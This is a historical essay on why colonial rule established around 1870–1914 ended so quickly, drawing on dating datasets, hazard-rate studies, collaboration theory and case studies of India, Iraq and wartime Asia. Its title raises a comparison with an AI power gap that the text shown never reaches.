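# Why industrial-era colonial rule ended within about a century, and whether a power gap from AI would last longer

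## How long colonial rule lasted and what it rested on before 1914

Colonial rule is government by a foreign state that denies the people it governs equal citizenship. Between about 1870 and 1914 a few industrial states, with Britain and France well ahead of the others, imposed it on most of Africa and much of Asia. By 1975 nearly all of it had ended. The historians Jansen and Osterhammel count 163 colonies in 1913, 68 in 1965 and 33 in 1995 in *Decolonization as Moment and Process*. By their figures, some 644 million people lived in colonies, protectorates and similar dependencies in 1938, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada. About 2 million people live in the territories that the United Nations still lists as "non-self-governing".

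The *metropole* is the state that rules a colony. It exercises *formal rule* when it holds legal sovereignty over the territory and governs through a colonial administration. Historians use the term *informal empire* when a state steers a nominally independent country through trade, debt or military threat, as Britain did before 1914 in China, Iran, the Ottoman Empire and parts of Latin America. *Decolonization* is the end of formal rule and its replacement by a sovereign state. Jansen and Osterhammel also include a change of values in their definition: rule by people whom most of the population regards as alien lost its legitimacy, in their view probably for good. The *power gap* is the difference in wealth and military capacity between two societies. On the whole, the power gap between colonies and their old metropoles stayed as wide after independence as before.

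Fieldhouse (1965), in *Epilogue*, the last chapter of a history of the colonial empires that he later extended to 1981, goes through the usual reasons why empires fall and finds that none of them explains the end of the colonial empires. Victorious enemies took Germany's colonies in 1919, and Italy and Japan lost theirs during and after the Second World War. But Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and the United States finished that war on the winning side, and Spain and Portugal stayed out of it. Fieldhouse also judged that Europe and America were relatively richer and more powerful in the middle of the century than ever before. That was true of Britain and France in relation to places such as Kenya and Cambodia, though both had clearly lost ground to the United States and the Soviet Union.

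### Was it less than a century?

Whether this wave of colonial rule lasted less than a century, as people often say, depends a good deal on which start date is used. In the table below, the "usual start" is the year from which histories of the colony commonly date foreign rule. The two right-hand columns come from *Impacts of Colonialism*, a survey in which the sociologists Ziltener and Kunzler dated the beginning and end of foreign domination for 83 countries in Africa and Asia.

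| Colony (metropole) | Usual start | Independence | Years | Start in Ziltener and Kunzler | Their years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea (Japan) | 1910 | 1945 | 35 | 1876 | 69 |
| Morocco (France, Spain) | 1912 | 1956 | 44 | 1903 | 53 |
| Nigeria (Britain) | 1900 | 1960 | 60 | 1851 | 109 |
| Burma (Britain) | 1885 | 1948 | 63 | 1826 | 122 |
| Kenya (Britain) | 1895 | 1963 | 68 | 1505 | 315, with gaps |
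| Congo (Leopold II, then Belgium) | 1885 | 1960 | 75 | 1879 | 81 |
| Mozambique (Portugal) | 1885 | 1975 | 90 | 1505 | 470 |
| Algeria (France) | 1830 | 1962 | 132 | 1830 | 132 |
| India (Britain) | 1757 | 1947 | 190, of which 89 under the Crown | 1757 | 190 |
| Indonesia (Netherlands) | 1619 | 1949 | 330 | 1619 | 343, to 1962 |

Colonial rule lasted less than a century in seven of the ten territories by the usual dates, but only in Korea, Morocco and the Congo by Ziltener and Kunzler's dates.

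In the University of Zurich's *Duration of Colonialism*, Ziltener and Kunzler date colonial rule from when a foreign power in fact began to exercise sovereignty over a significant part of the territory or its people, regardless of legal declarations. Control of the treasury counts, but a raid, a trading station or a fort on a river island does not. They therefore begin Egypt's colonial period in 1876, when Britain and France took charge of its public finances, six years before British troops occupied the country. They consider a country sovereign only when it can ally itself with whomever it likes, so they end the period in 1956, when the last troops left the Suez Canal. This gives 80 years, while counting from the occupation to Britain's declaration of Egypt's independence in 1922 gives 40.

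The principle is sensible but gives odd results on a coast. Kenya's date of 1505 marks the arrival of the Portuguese at its ports, but Europeans did not govern the highlands around what is now Nairobi until almost four centuries later. Becker (2019), in *Introducing COLDAT*, found the same problem when he merged four datasets that social scientists use for colonial dates. Their starting years for Portuguese rule in Mozambique range from 1505 to 1885. He observes that colonizers often held the coast long before they reached the interior. Such cases are extreme. On average, each dataset is within ten years of his combined dates, and the datasets differ less on when colonial rule ended than on when it began.

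The length of British rule in India, which ended in 1947, depends on whether the East India Company counts as the ruler. The Company, a chartered trading company with its own army, controlled Bengal from 1757, and the British Crown took over its territories only in 1858. Algeria was under French rule for more than a century by any count. France captured Algiers in 1830 and declared the country part of its national territory in 1848, 114 years before independence in 1962. Algeria was also a settler colony, where immigrants from the ruling country formed a large and lasting population.

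Ziltener and Kunzler's full list allows a broader but rougher check, since it includes China, Turkey and Siam, which belong to informal empire. Even with dates chosen to catch early domination, 46 of 82 countries spent less than a century under foreign domination, and the median was 93 years. These figures leave out Mongolia, for which the list records no colonial period, and correct Senegal's end date from 1906 to 1960, when the country became independent.

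The claim that colonial rule ended within about a century is much safer for the conquests of 1870 to 1914 alone, but only because of their dates. A colony taken in 1885 and given up in 1960 lasted 75 years. The National Archives' *UK Government*, a short account of how Britain staffed its empire, puts British rule in the interior of Africa at 60 to 70 years, which is simply the time between the scramble for the continent and the wave of independence around 1960. These dates don't explain why colonial rule ended in so many places when it did.

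### Old and young colonies ended together

The sociologist David Strang tested one natural answer, that colonies grow up. Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, examined the breakdown of Western overseas empires over nearly five centuries, using rates of the kind that demographers use for deaths. A hazard rate is the share of those still at risk to whom an event happens in a given period:

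hazard in a year = colonies that become independent during the year ÷ colonies that exist when the year begins

The hazard of independence is the share of colonies at the start of a year that become independent by its end. If 5 out of 100 do so, the hazard is 5 per cent. One can calculate it by date, taking all the colonies of 1820 and then all those of 1920, or by age, taking all colonies in their tenth year and then all those in their hundredth, whatever the century. If colonies gradually developed towards independence, the hazard would rise with age. If the cause lay in the wider world, the hazard would jump at certain dates for old and new colonies alike.

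Strang found that the rate of decolonization varied greatly by date but hardly at all by the colony's age. He used nonparametric estimates, which come directly from the data without assuming a shape for the curve.

Ziltener and Kunzler's dates are rough, but they show a jump in the rate at which countries left foreign domination. In 1920 about 80 of the countries in their data were under some form of it. Over the next twenty years Iran, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Siam left, a rate of about a quarter of one per cent a year. None of the four had a colonial governor. Of the 49 countries still under foreign domination at the start of 1960, 17, or 35 per cent, became independent that year. They included Chad, after 60 years of French domination, and Senegal, after 144. Of the 82 endings in the data, 69 fall between 1945 and 1975, while the beginnings range from 1502 to 1918.

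We can therefore infer little about the late conquests from how briefly they lasted. If nearly all colonies end around the same date, one that began fifty years later lasts about fifty years less. Britain finished conquering Burma more than a century after it won control of Bengal, and left the two countries within five months of each other. On this evidence, nothing about industrial conquest itself made colonial rule fragile.

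Most of the colonies that became independent after 1945 had belonged to their metropole only since the last decades of the nineteenth century, and few looked like nations in the making even in 1939. They became independent sooner than they would have under an expectation Fieldhouse describes, that colonies would take as long as the American ones that broke away from Europe. The American colonies had between one and a half and three centuries to become mature societies with a sense of their own identity. On that timetable, Chad would have become independent in 2050 at the earliest.

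Strang concludes that the processes behind decolonization were mainly external to the colony: the presence of a dominant world power, the rise of an anticolonial political language, and the spread of independence from one colony to the next, within and across empires. This goes slightly further than the evidence allows. If a colony's chance of independence at a given time does not change with its age, that rules out a gradual internal development starting at annexation. It does not rule out internal changes that reached many colonies in the same decades, such as the growth of towns, schools and newspapers, because these would also show up as an effect of the date. Independence can also spread to another colony only if people inside it take it up.

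Strang argues in *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994) that European states extended political and social rights to their own citizens but withheld them from colonial subjects, so the gap between the two kept widening. Meanwhile, the nation-state model reached the colonies, where nationalists built movements on it. In his account, the colonial powers were unwilling to admit colonized people as full members, and they found it distasteful to crush movements that followed Western models.

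Jansen and Osterhammel think it naive to ask why overseas empires ended at all, and prefer to ask why the process began when it did. They group the explanations into five types: a transfer of power planned by the metropole, liberation by national movements, a switch to cheaper economic control without rule, the shedding of a burden, and the pressure of superpower politics after 1945. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, but any of them has to account for why Senegal and Chad became independent at about the same time. Knowing what colonial rule had rested on helps explain how it could end in so many places at once.

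### Few officials and little money

Very few Europeans administered the colonies. In the late 1930s, barely 3,000 European administrators governed nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies, or about one for every 30,000 people. These figures come from *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens, 2009), which used official staff lists and colonial population records. There is little reason to think that administrators were more numerous before 1914, when several of these administrations were hardly a decade old. India had even fewer senior officials relative to its population. The Indian Civil Service, which filled the senior posts, had little more than 1,000 members around 1900 in a country of nearly 300 million people, about a fifth of whom lived in princely states under Indian rulers.

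These counts understate the European presence because they leave out soldiers, police officers, engineers and doctors. The popular claim that Britain ran its empire with 4,000 civil servants mislabels the men who administered the colonies. As the National Archives account explains, they were not British civil servants, because each colonial government employed its own. Killingray, in a review of a book on these services by the historian Anthony Kirk-Greene, notes that officials in India had to deal with large famines and with violence between religious communities. Large famines were rare elsewhere in the empire, and he thinks the few officials there could usually keep control without much anxiety.

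Colonial governments were short of money for the same reason they were short of men. The British government expected each colony to cover its costs from its own taxes and customs duties, and treated Treasury grants as temporary. A French finance law of April 1900 similarly required France's colonies to pay for their civil administration and gendarmerie, while the French state continued to pay most military costs. India paid for its own army, including the British regiments stationed there, and sent money to London every year for pensions, interest and the government department that supervised it.

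Colonial powers had little reason to spend more on their colonies. A few possessions, above all British India and the Dutch East Indies, brought real wealth. But according to *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*, most European colonies acquired after 1880 mattered little as markets or sources of raw materials, and much of the British Empire served to protect the route to India. Richens describes the result in Africa as colonialism on the cheap. It spared taxpayers at home but left the colonial state weak. Ziltener and Kunzler cite work on former British colonies by the political sociologist Matthew Lange, who argues that governments ruling through local authorities often could not carry out a policy outside the capital and could fall back only on coercion.

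### Soldiers, clerks and chiefs

Most of the daily work of government therefore fell to people from the colonized societies. Historians call them *collaborators*, people or groups who serve or support colonial rule in return for some benefit, and many historians use the term without moral judgement. The British historian Ronald Robinson made collaborators the centre of a theory in the 1970s. According to *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, earlier theories had looked for the causes of imperialism in Europe, whereas Robinson held that local collaboration helped to create empires, then to preserve them, and eventually to dissolve them. In 1972 he sought a single theory to explain both how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed to manipulate the societies of Africa and Asia and how quite small nationalist elites later persuaded the Europeans to leave.

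The theory describes a bargain between a governor, who has a small staff and knows little of the country, and a local leader such as a chief, prince or merchant, who has followers, local knowledge and usually rivals. The governor offers the leader a salary, protection, a share of the revenue or support against those rivals. In return, the leader delivers taxes, labour and recruits, and keeps the peace. His followers desert him if he concedes too much to the governor, and the governor looks for someone else if he concedes too little. Colonial rule lasts as long as enough local leaders find the bargain worth making. Robinson concluded that when the rulers run out of such people, they either choose to leave or are forced to.

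Such a bargain could be fairly equal at first. Bührer's chapter of the book describes how the first British representatives at Hyderabad, a large state in southern India, had to follow Indo-Persian forms of diplomacy between about 1779 and 1815. The court saw them as possible clients, or at best as auxiliaries. The ruler, the Nizam, would cooperate only if the British supplied him with troops to use against his Indian enemies.

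In Africa a century later, officials had the upper hand but could not govern without chiefs. Richens stresses that this was true in every empire, whether or not the metropole professed a doctrine of "indirect rule", the British name for government through existing authorities. Where there was no chief, officials created one, but he was useful to them only if the community found him credible. A report from Sierra Leone in 1935 describes administrative officers who had to trace a people's history and institutions before they reorganised its government. Because officials had based their authority on custom, they had to respect it, and their attempts to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land had little success. The arrangement also greatly helped them, because Africans who wanted land or office competed with one another over whose claim custom supported and did not challenge the colonial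 state. An official in Ghana (then the Gold Coast) reported in 1930 that any disturbances were invariably "faction fights".

The armies were also largely local. After the rebellion of 1857, the government of India kept about two Indian soldiers for every British one, and the colonial forces in tropical Africa consisted mostly of Africans under European officers. Even when these forces weren't fighting, their presence made the bargains easier to strike. Bührer and colleagues treat coercion and cooperation as closely linked, because when cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it by violence. Before 1914 it usually succeeded, but governments later lost this advantage over insurgents.

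Bührer and colleagues dislike Robinson's word "collaboration" because in much of Europe it recalls those who served the Nazi occupation. They prefer "cooperation" for most cases and keep "collaboration" for people who served an empire knowing that it would wreck the existing order. Ghulam Husain Khan, a Bengal official of the 1770s, might be one. He described how the Company's officials were draining Bengal of its wealth, yet he offered the British his services. Bührer and colleagues also think Robinson divides people too neatly into Europeans and local elites, with too little room for interpreters, guards, teachers and others of modest rank.

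Bührer and colleagues also remark that the thesis may have been something of a truism. No small group governs a large population without help, and if the governor's departure is the only evidence that the collaborators have run out, the theory explains nothing. It becomes informative when the bargain can be seen failing beforehand, as when clerks resign or soldiers refuse an order. Bührer and colleagues also report a more specific version, in which colonial states in the late nineteenth century replaced chiefs and similar intermediaries with bureaucracies, lost touch with their subjects, and so prepared the way for their own end. That is hard to reconcile with Richens's account of tropical Africa, where a handful of administrators still relied on chiefs in the late 1930s. It may fit the more heavily administered colonies better.

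### What the rival powers agreed

Collaborators could bargain harder with a colonial power when they had someone else to turn to. Before 1914 they seldom did, because the states that might have helped them were dividing up the same continents and had mostly agreed not to interfere with one another's subjects.

Fourteen states met in Berlin in the winter of 1884–85 to settle their disputes over trade and territory in Africa. No African ruler took part. The General Act that they signed in February 1885 required a power that took new land on the African coast, or declared a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could raise any claims of their own. A power that occupied part of the coast also had to keep enough authority there to protect existing rights and freedom of trade. The powers drew most of the continent's colonial borders in separate treaties over the following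 years, although many later accounts credit the conference. Once its rivals had accepted a claim, a colonial power could hold the territory with a force that was large enough to control the people there, even if it was too small to fight a European war.

Rivalry between empires continued, but it gave colonized people little to hope for. Jansen and Osterhammel write that until the twentieth century, everyone concerned assumed a new empire would replace any that disappeared. Filipino nationalists, for example, declared independence from Spain in June 1898, and within a year they were at war with the United States, which had bought the islands in the peace treaty with Spain.

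The powers also agreed to keep modern firearms out of African hands. In July 1890 seventeen of them signed a General Act in Brussels, aimed chiefly at the slave trade. Because slave raiders depended on guns, the act banned imports of rifles and their ammunition across a belt of Africa from 20 degrees north to 22 degrees south. Governments could still arm their own troops and license individual owners, and traders could sell flintlock muskets and common gunpowder under official supervision. This left nearly everyone outside the colonial forces with only muskets to buy lawfully. Such a ban works only while every state that makes rifles supports it, and even in these years some rifles got through. Dealers shipped them out of Muscat, on the Arabian coast, and Ethiopia, which had kept its independence, bought them in large numbers through the French port of Djibouti.

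## The First World War and the growth of mass nationalism, 1914–1939

The agreements that had kept colonial powers out of one another's territories broke down in August 1914. The Ottoman sultan, Germany's ally, called on Muslims under British, French and Russian rule to rebel, but few did. Britain armed and funded an Arab revolt against him. The war weakened colonial rule more through the men and money that the colonial powers demanded from their own colonies, and through the promises they made in return.

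### Soldiers, debts and promises

India sent over a million soldiers and labourers overseas, and more than 60,000 of them died. France raised about half a million soldiers in its colonies and brought in some 200,000 colonial workers for its factories and docks. In East Africa, where disease killed pack animals, British forces recruited about a million carriers to move their supplies, and roughly 100,000 of them died.

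Local collaborators had to find many of the men recruited for the war. A chief could supply labourers for a road without losing his followers, but he risked losing them if he sent their sons to fight in Europe. In late 1915 villages between the Volta and Bani rivers in French West Africa rebelled against recruitment, and the French army needed months to defeat them.

The war also left the colonial powers poorer. Britain's national debt rose from about £650 million in 1914 to more than £7 billion in 1919, and the country owed the United States some $4 billion. India's government gave Britain £100 million towards the war, about a year of its revenue, and raised taxes to pay for the gift while prices roughly doubled.

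Governments that needed recruits and quiet colonies made political promises. In August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the minister responsible for India, announced that Britain aimed to gradually develop self-governing institutions there. In November 1918 Britain and France promised national governments to the peoples of Syria and Mesopotamia (roughly modern Iraq). Blaise Diagne, the first black African in the French parliament, recruited more than 60,000 West Africans in 1918 and presented military service as a way to earn rights.

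The peace brought much less than many had expected. Under an act of 1919, Indian ministers answerable to elected councils took charge of education, health and agriculture in the provinces, but British governors kept control of the police and most of the money. Another law that year extended the government of India's wartime power to detain suspects without trial. On 13 April, during protests against that law, troops at Amritsar fired into an unarmed crowd in an enclosed space. The official inquiry counted 379 dead, while the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, put the number at about 1,000.

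### The Wilsonian moment

*Self-determination* is the principle that a people may choose its own government. In 1917, the Bolsheviks demanded it for colonies as well as for Europe. US President Woodrow Wilson was more cautious at first. His Fourteen Points of January 1918 do not contain the word, and on colonies he asked only that their peoples' interests count equally with the claims of the governments concerned. But a month later he called self-determination "an imperative principle of action", and American propaganda spread his speeches around the world.

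Erez Manela's *The Wilsonian Moment* (2007) traces the reception of Wilson's words in Egypt, India, Korea and China from late 1918 to the spring of 1919. Nationalists in all four countries took them to apply generally and prepared to present their claims at the peace conference in Paris.

In Egypt, Saad Zaghlul, a former minister, asked the British authorities to let him lead a delegation to Europe. They refused, and in March 1919 deported him to Malta. Students, lawyers, tram drivers and civil servants went on strike, while villagers tore up railway lines. At least 800 Egyptians died before Britain regained control. Britain released Zaghlul in April and let him travel to Paris, but the United States recognised Britain's protectorate over Egypt around the time he arrived. The Indian National Congress chose its own delegates for Paris, but the British refused a passport to one of them, the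 veteran nationalist Bal Gangadhar Tilak.

Koreans under Japanese rule declared independence on 1 March 1919, and hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated over the following weeks. Japan's government counted about 550 dead, while Korean nationalists counted about 7,500. China was already independent, but the Paris Peace Conference awarded Japan the rights that Germany had held in the Chinese province of Shandong. Students protested against the decision in Beijing on 4 May, and China refused to sign the peace treaty with Germany.

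Manela's evidence is strongest for the leaders, whose petitions quote Wilson and date from the same few months. It explains less about the crowds. Egyptian villagers had lost animals, grain and labour to the British army, and in India an influenza epidemic had just killed at least 12 million people. Not every petitioner asked for independence. The Vietnamese activist who later became Ho Chi Minh asked the conference for equal justice, a free press and representation in the French parliament.

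### Colonial rule as a temporary trust

The victors kept their own colonies and divided up Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. Each of the divided territories became a *mandate*, which a state governed on behalf of the new League of Nations rather than annexing outright. The League's Covenant described the welfare of the inhabitants as "a sacred trust of civilisation".

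Only the Arab mandates were explicitly temporary. The Covenant provisionally recognised Iraq, Syria with Lebanon, and Palestine as independent nations that would receive advice and assistance until they could "stand alone". Tanganyika, Rwanda-Burundi, Togo and Cameroon came under ordinary colonial administration, with rules that banned slavery and allowed military training of Africans only for police work and local defence. South Africa, Australia, New Zealand and Japan could govern South West Africa and the Pacific mandates as parts of their own territory.

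Every mandatory power had to report each year to a commission in Geneva. The commission could question that power's officials and read petitions from the inhabitants, but it had no inspectors and could not punish anyone. People inside a mandate had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about. Although the system freed no one by force, it made some colonial powers justify their rule in public. In the Arab mandates, they had to justify it as preparation for their own departure.

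### How colonial government produced nationalists

Colonial nationalism grew out of the shortage of European officials. Colonial governments could not afford to bring all their clerks, teachers, interpreters and railway staff from Europe, so they opened schools to train local people. The graduates could read the laws, newspapers and political writings of the ruling country, but they found that the better posts were closed to them. The entrance examination for the Indian Civil Service took place only in London until 1922, and in 1915 Indians held about 5 per cent of its posts.

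These careers also stayed within the colony's borders. A clerk might work in several of its towns alongside colleagues from distant regions, but he could not hope for a post in the ruling country. The political scientist Benedict Anderson argued in *Imagined Communities* (1983) that such people therefore came to think of the colony or province as their nation, even where its inhabitants spoke many languages. The language of government helped them do this. The Dutch ran much of their administration in the East Indies in Malay, and in 1928 a congress of young nationalists there adopted a form of it, which they called Indonesian, as the language of a single nation.

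An educated minority could write petitions, but to stop a railway it had to connect its own complaints with those of peasants and workers, who cared more about rent, taxes, wages and forced labour. In 1920 the Indian National Congress lowered its membership fee and organised its branches by language, so that it could address villagers in their own language. After 1929 the Depression helped such parties, because crop prices fell by about half in many colonies while taxes and debts stayed the same.

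Wimmer and Feinstein, in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001* (2010), tested parts of Anderson's account on 145 present-day countries. They counted a country as a nation-state once it had a constitution in the name of a nation of equal citizens and controlled its own foreign policy. For each year before that, they estimated how various conditions affected the chance *h* that it would become one:

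ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a condition, such as the literacy rate or the number of wars, and each *b* is its estimated weight. A rise of one in *x* multiplies the odds of becoming a nation-state by *e* to the power *b*. In the main model, having a national organisation has a weight of 1.087, which roughly triples the odds. A war in the territory during the previous year raises the odds by about 60 per cent, and a war elsewhere in the same empire raises them by about a third. The odds also rise when other parts of the empire have recently become nation-states.

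Literacy had no reliable effect. Neither did a territory's earlier existence as a province or state, even among European colonies, where Anderson's argument should apply best. These results are evidence against the idea that a colony had to become a nation of readers before it could become independent. They are weaker evidence about the small class of frustrated clerks, because adult literacy is a poor measure of how many people had finished secondary school or lost a promotion to a European. Wimmer and Feinstein also had to interpolate many of their literacy figures across decades, and they acknowledge that they tested whether conditions and outcomes are correlated, not whether Anderson's mechanism links them.

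### India withdraws its cooperation

Mohandas Gandhi, who had led campaigns for the rights of Indians in South Africa, saw that colonial government was thinly staffed and concluded that Indians could end British rule by withdrawing the help it relied on. "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them," he wrote in 1909, about sixty years before Robinson published his theory of collaboration.

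The Congress adopted this plan in 1920, in alliance with Muslims protesting against the treatment of the defeated Ottoman sultan. Supporters of non-cooperation gave up British titles and boycotted government schools, law courts, elections and foreign cloth. In later stages, the Congress planned to ask officials, police and soldiers to resign and landholders to refuse to pay their taxes. Imports of foreign cloth fell by nearly half in a year, and the government had imprisoned about 30,000 people by early 1922. That February, a crowd at Chauri Chaura, in northern India, set fire to a police station and killed 22 policemen. Gandhi, who insisted on non-violence, called off the campaign just before its first large refusal of taxes.

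A smaller dispute shows why the tax strike worried officials more than the boycott of schools. In 1928 the government of Bombay raised the land tax by 22 per cent in Bardoli, a subdistrict of fewer than 100,000 people. Landholders refused to pay, and many village headmen, who kept the records and collected the money, resigned. Officials then had to go from farm to farm, seizing buffaloes and land. Neighbours refused to bid for the seized property, and the Congress organised a boycott of anyone who did. The government was soon spending more on collection than the extra tax was worth. It agreed to an inquiry, which cut the increase to about 6 per cent.

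A government could tolerate defeat in one district like Bardoli, or send large numbers of police there, but it could not do either in every district at once. The Indian Civil Service was still tiny, and a typical district had around a million inhabitants. The police numbered fewer than 200,000, nearly all of them Indian, in a country of some 350 million people.

Gandhi began a second campaign, civil disobedience, in March 1930. He walked about 240 miles to the sea and collected salt, breaking the government's monopoly. The salt tax brought in only a modest part of the revenue, but everyone paid it, and anyone near the coast could break the law. Some peasants also withheld land tax, and crowds picketed shops that sold liquor or foreign cloth. By official figures, the government imprisoned about 60,000 people within a year. In April 1930, two platoons of Indian soldiers at Peshawar refused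 to go into action against a crowd, which alarmed officials more than any other incident in the campaign.

But refusals of that kind remained rare. Most soldiers, police and clerks kept working, and the princes and large landowners on whom Britain relied kept supporting it. Outside the north-western frontier, far fewer Muslims took part than in 1920. When the campaign resumed in 1932 after a truce, the government banned the Congress, seized its funds and arrested its organisers before they could act, and by 1934 it had defeated the campaign.

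The colonial government won by force, but it still needed Indian partners. The Government of India Act of 1935 handed nearly all provincial government to elected ministers and extended the vote to about 30 million people. The Congress won the elections of 1937 and formed governments in seven of the eleven provinces, where British district officers now took instructions from people the state had recently imprisoned. By 1939 nearly half the members of the Indian Civil Service were Indian. An official or landowner who wanted a secure future had good reason to stay on terms with the Congress as well as with the British. Robinson's bargain was visibly failing before independence, as many collaborators still worked with the British but had begun to prepare for a change of rulers.

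### Iraq and the price of victory

Colonial powers could still win wars in these years. Spain and France defeated the Rif republic in northern Morocco in 1926, France put down a revolt in Syria in 1927, and Italy completed its conquest of Libya in the early 1930s. Iraq is the clearest case of a colonial power winning and then deciding that direct rule cost too much.

Britain had conquered Iraq during the war and governed it through British officers, many of them trained in India. In the summer of 1920, soon after the allied powers assigned Britain the mandate for Iraq, tribes along the middle Euphrates rebelled, with support from Shia clerics and from former Ottoman officers in the towns. The rebels objected to taxes, intrusive officials and the mandate itself. Britain brought in reinforcements from India and suppressed the revolt by the end of the year. Several hundred British and Indian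 soldiers died, as did at least 6,000 Iraqis by most estimates. The campaign cost about £40 million, while British newspapers were demanding lower taxes.

Winston Churchill, who became colonial secretary in 1921, took steps to cut British military spending in Iraq. The Royal Air Force took over the country's defence in 1922 with eight squadrons, supported by armoured cars and locally recruited troops. Aircraft could reach a distant village within hours. If a tribe refused to pay its taxes or hand over its rifles, the air force usually dropped a warning and then bombed houses and livestock until the tribe submitted. Military spending fell from more than £20 million in 1921–22 to less than £5 million a few years later.

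Britain could punish a village by bombing it, but it needed people on the ground to assess taxes, judge disputes and police roads, so it established an Arab government in Iraq. It chose Faisal as king. He had been a leader of the wartime Arab revolt, and the French had just driven him out of Syria. A controlled referendum in 1921 reported 96 per cent support for him. Many of his ministers and officers had served the Ottomans. British advisers sat in the ministries, and sheikhs with large landholdings gained favourable taxes and seats in parliament.

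In October 1932 Iraq became the first mandate to gain formal independence and join the League. A 1930 treaty left Britain with two air bases, the right to move troops through the country in wartime and a 25-year alliance. A foreign consortium with a large British share controlled the main oil concession. Iraq was not yet sovereign by the test that Ziltener and Kunzler apply to Egypt, which is whether a state can choose its own allies. Britain had exchanged formal rule for informal empire, keeping what it most wanted at a fraction of the expense. The revolt had made direct rule more expensive, which mattered more to a government with other debts to pay than the revolt's military failure.

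### How much does nationalism explain?

Scholars disagree about whether movements such as the Congress brought down colonial rule or grew strong because it was already failing. They disagree partly because some study wars, others study protests, and others study the recognition of new states.

In *From Empire to Nation-State*, Wimmer and Min (2006) studied 484 wars fought between 1816 and 2001, each with more than 1,000 battle deaths. They assigned each war to the present-day country where it was fought and measured how long before or after the creation of a nation-state there it occurred. Wars were more than twice as common around the time a nation-state was created as several decades before or after, and wars of secession peaked just before it. Wimmer and Min argue that people who believe a state should belong to its nation see rule by outsiders as illegitimate, and that this belief also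 encourages new states to fight over borders and minorities.

The pattern is clear, but Wimmer and Min take the spread of nationalism as given and examine its consequences. Their threshold of 1,000 battle deaths also excludes the Congress campaigns, the largest nationalist movement of the period. They report another peak in wars 70 to 100 years after an empire incorporated a territory, and nearly half of these were nationalist wars of secession. For territories taken in the late nineteenth century, this peak falls largely after 1945, so Strang's finding on the age of colonies suggests that it reflects the date rather than a natural lifespan of colonial rule.

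In *Rethinking the End of Empire* (2024), the political scientist Lynn Tesser doubts that most of this unrest was nationalist. Drawing on recent work by historians, she argues that few people under imperial rule thought of themselves mainly as members of a nation. Local elites often wanted more autonomy or a higher position, while peasants and workers had other grievances. Great powers mistook these aims and grievances for nationalism, or found it useful to call them that, and responded by recognising new states under elites they could work with.

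Iraq, with its imported king and favoured sheikhs, fits this account well, although Tesser gives the Ottoman Empire's eastern lands little space. Only one of her five main chapters covers colonial Asia and Africa. She also defines a state by great-power recognition, so the great powers are decisive partly by definition. A movement can also be strong when its members have mixed motives. A villager who withheld his tax because the price of cotton had fallen cost the government as much as one who withheld it for India. The Congress provided the organisation that made them act in the same month.

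Adria Lawrence, also a political scientist, argues in *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism* (2013), a study of the French Empire, that most early critics of French rule wanted political equality within the empire, as Ho Chi Minh did in his 1919 petition. They turned to independence where France refused them equality. There was little demand for separation in Martinique, Guadeloupe and Réunion, where people received full political rights. In her view, France's refusal gave people a motive, but mass protest also needed an opportunity, which came when an invasion or France's own transfer of power disrupted colonial authority.

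Her most striking evidence comes from the Second World War, when nationalist protests broke out in nine of the eleven French colonies that foreign forces occupied and in none of the 21 that stayed under French control. She also used French archives to build a monthly record of nationalist events in Morocco from 1934 to 1956, and again found more events when French authority was in disorder.

McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues (2015) debated Lawrence's book with her in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18*. Harris Mylonas suggested that France may have given equal rights to small, long-held colonies because they were unlikely to leave anyway. Lawrence answered that France gave rights to some of Senegal's inhabitants and later tried to restrict those rights, so the same population can be studied under both policies. Paul MacDonald pointed out that India stayed under British control throughout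 the war but still had mass protests immediately afterwards. Lawrence replied that a movement can continue without a new disruption once it has formed.

That answer raises the same difficulty for 1920. No foreign army had invaded India by then, and the reforms of 1919 had transferred only a little power. Disappointed hopes of reform explain the anger well, but it is hard to find the opening that Lawrence's theory requires. India did have a party with branches across the country, grievances from the world war, and a method of protest that did not depend on the state's collapse. Nationalists in French colonies depended more on an invasion, because governments there allowed far less open politics. Lawrence does not claim that their movements were the main cause of decolonization. The disruptions she describes came first from foreign armies during the Second World War, and later from France itself,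 which handed powers to its African colonies in 1956 and 1958.

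## The Second World War and the loss of Asia, 1939–1949

Japan's armies did more to disrupt colonial rule than any other foreign armies. Between December 1941 and May 1942 they took Hong Kong, Malaya, Singapore, the Philippines, the Dutch East Indies and Burma. By the end of 1949 the Philippines, India, Pakistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia were all independent. Defeat by Japan explains only some of this, since Japan never occupied India or Ceylon. The war also left Britain in debt to its colonies, gave British officials reason to doubt the Indian forces, and made western Europe dependent on American money.

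### Defeat and occupation

On 15 February 1942 the garrison of about 85,000 at Singapore, Britain's main naval base in Asia, surrendered to a much smaller Japanese force. Thomas (2014), in *Europe, the War, and the Colonial World*, writes that such defeats destroyed whatever belief remained in European invincibility. Nobody can measure how far that belief had kept people obedient, but the effect of the defeats on government is clearer. In the Dutch East Indies, Japan interned about 100,000 European civilians, including nearly all the senior officials, and promoted Indonesians to some of their posts. Village heads, clerks and police mostly kept working. The colonial state had been cheap to run because it had so few Europeans at the top, but this also made it easy for an invader to take over.

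Japan also ruled as a colonial power, and its demands for rice and forced labour killed very large numbers of people. But it wanted local help against the Europeans, so it armed people whom the Europeans had been careful not to arm.

Before invading Burma, Japanese officers trained Aung San and some thirty other young nationalists, who marched in with the Japanese army in 1942 and recruited a force of their own. Japan declared Burma independent in 1943 but kept control of it. In March 1945 Aung San's army, by then about 10,000 strong, changed sides. The British accepted its help and returned to a country where the leading nationalist had his own soldiers. Britain left in January 1948.

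In October 1943 the Japanese set up a volunteer force in Java, PETA, which had about 37,000 men. Indonesians served as officers up to battalion commander, whereas the Dutch had trained very few Indonesian officers. Two nationalist leaders, Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta, declared Indonesia independent on 17 August 1945, two days after Japan announced its surrender. Former PETA men made up much of the new republic's army and used weapons from Japanese depots. British troops did not land in Java in any strength until six weeks after the declaration, and the Dutch came later.

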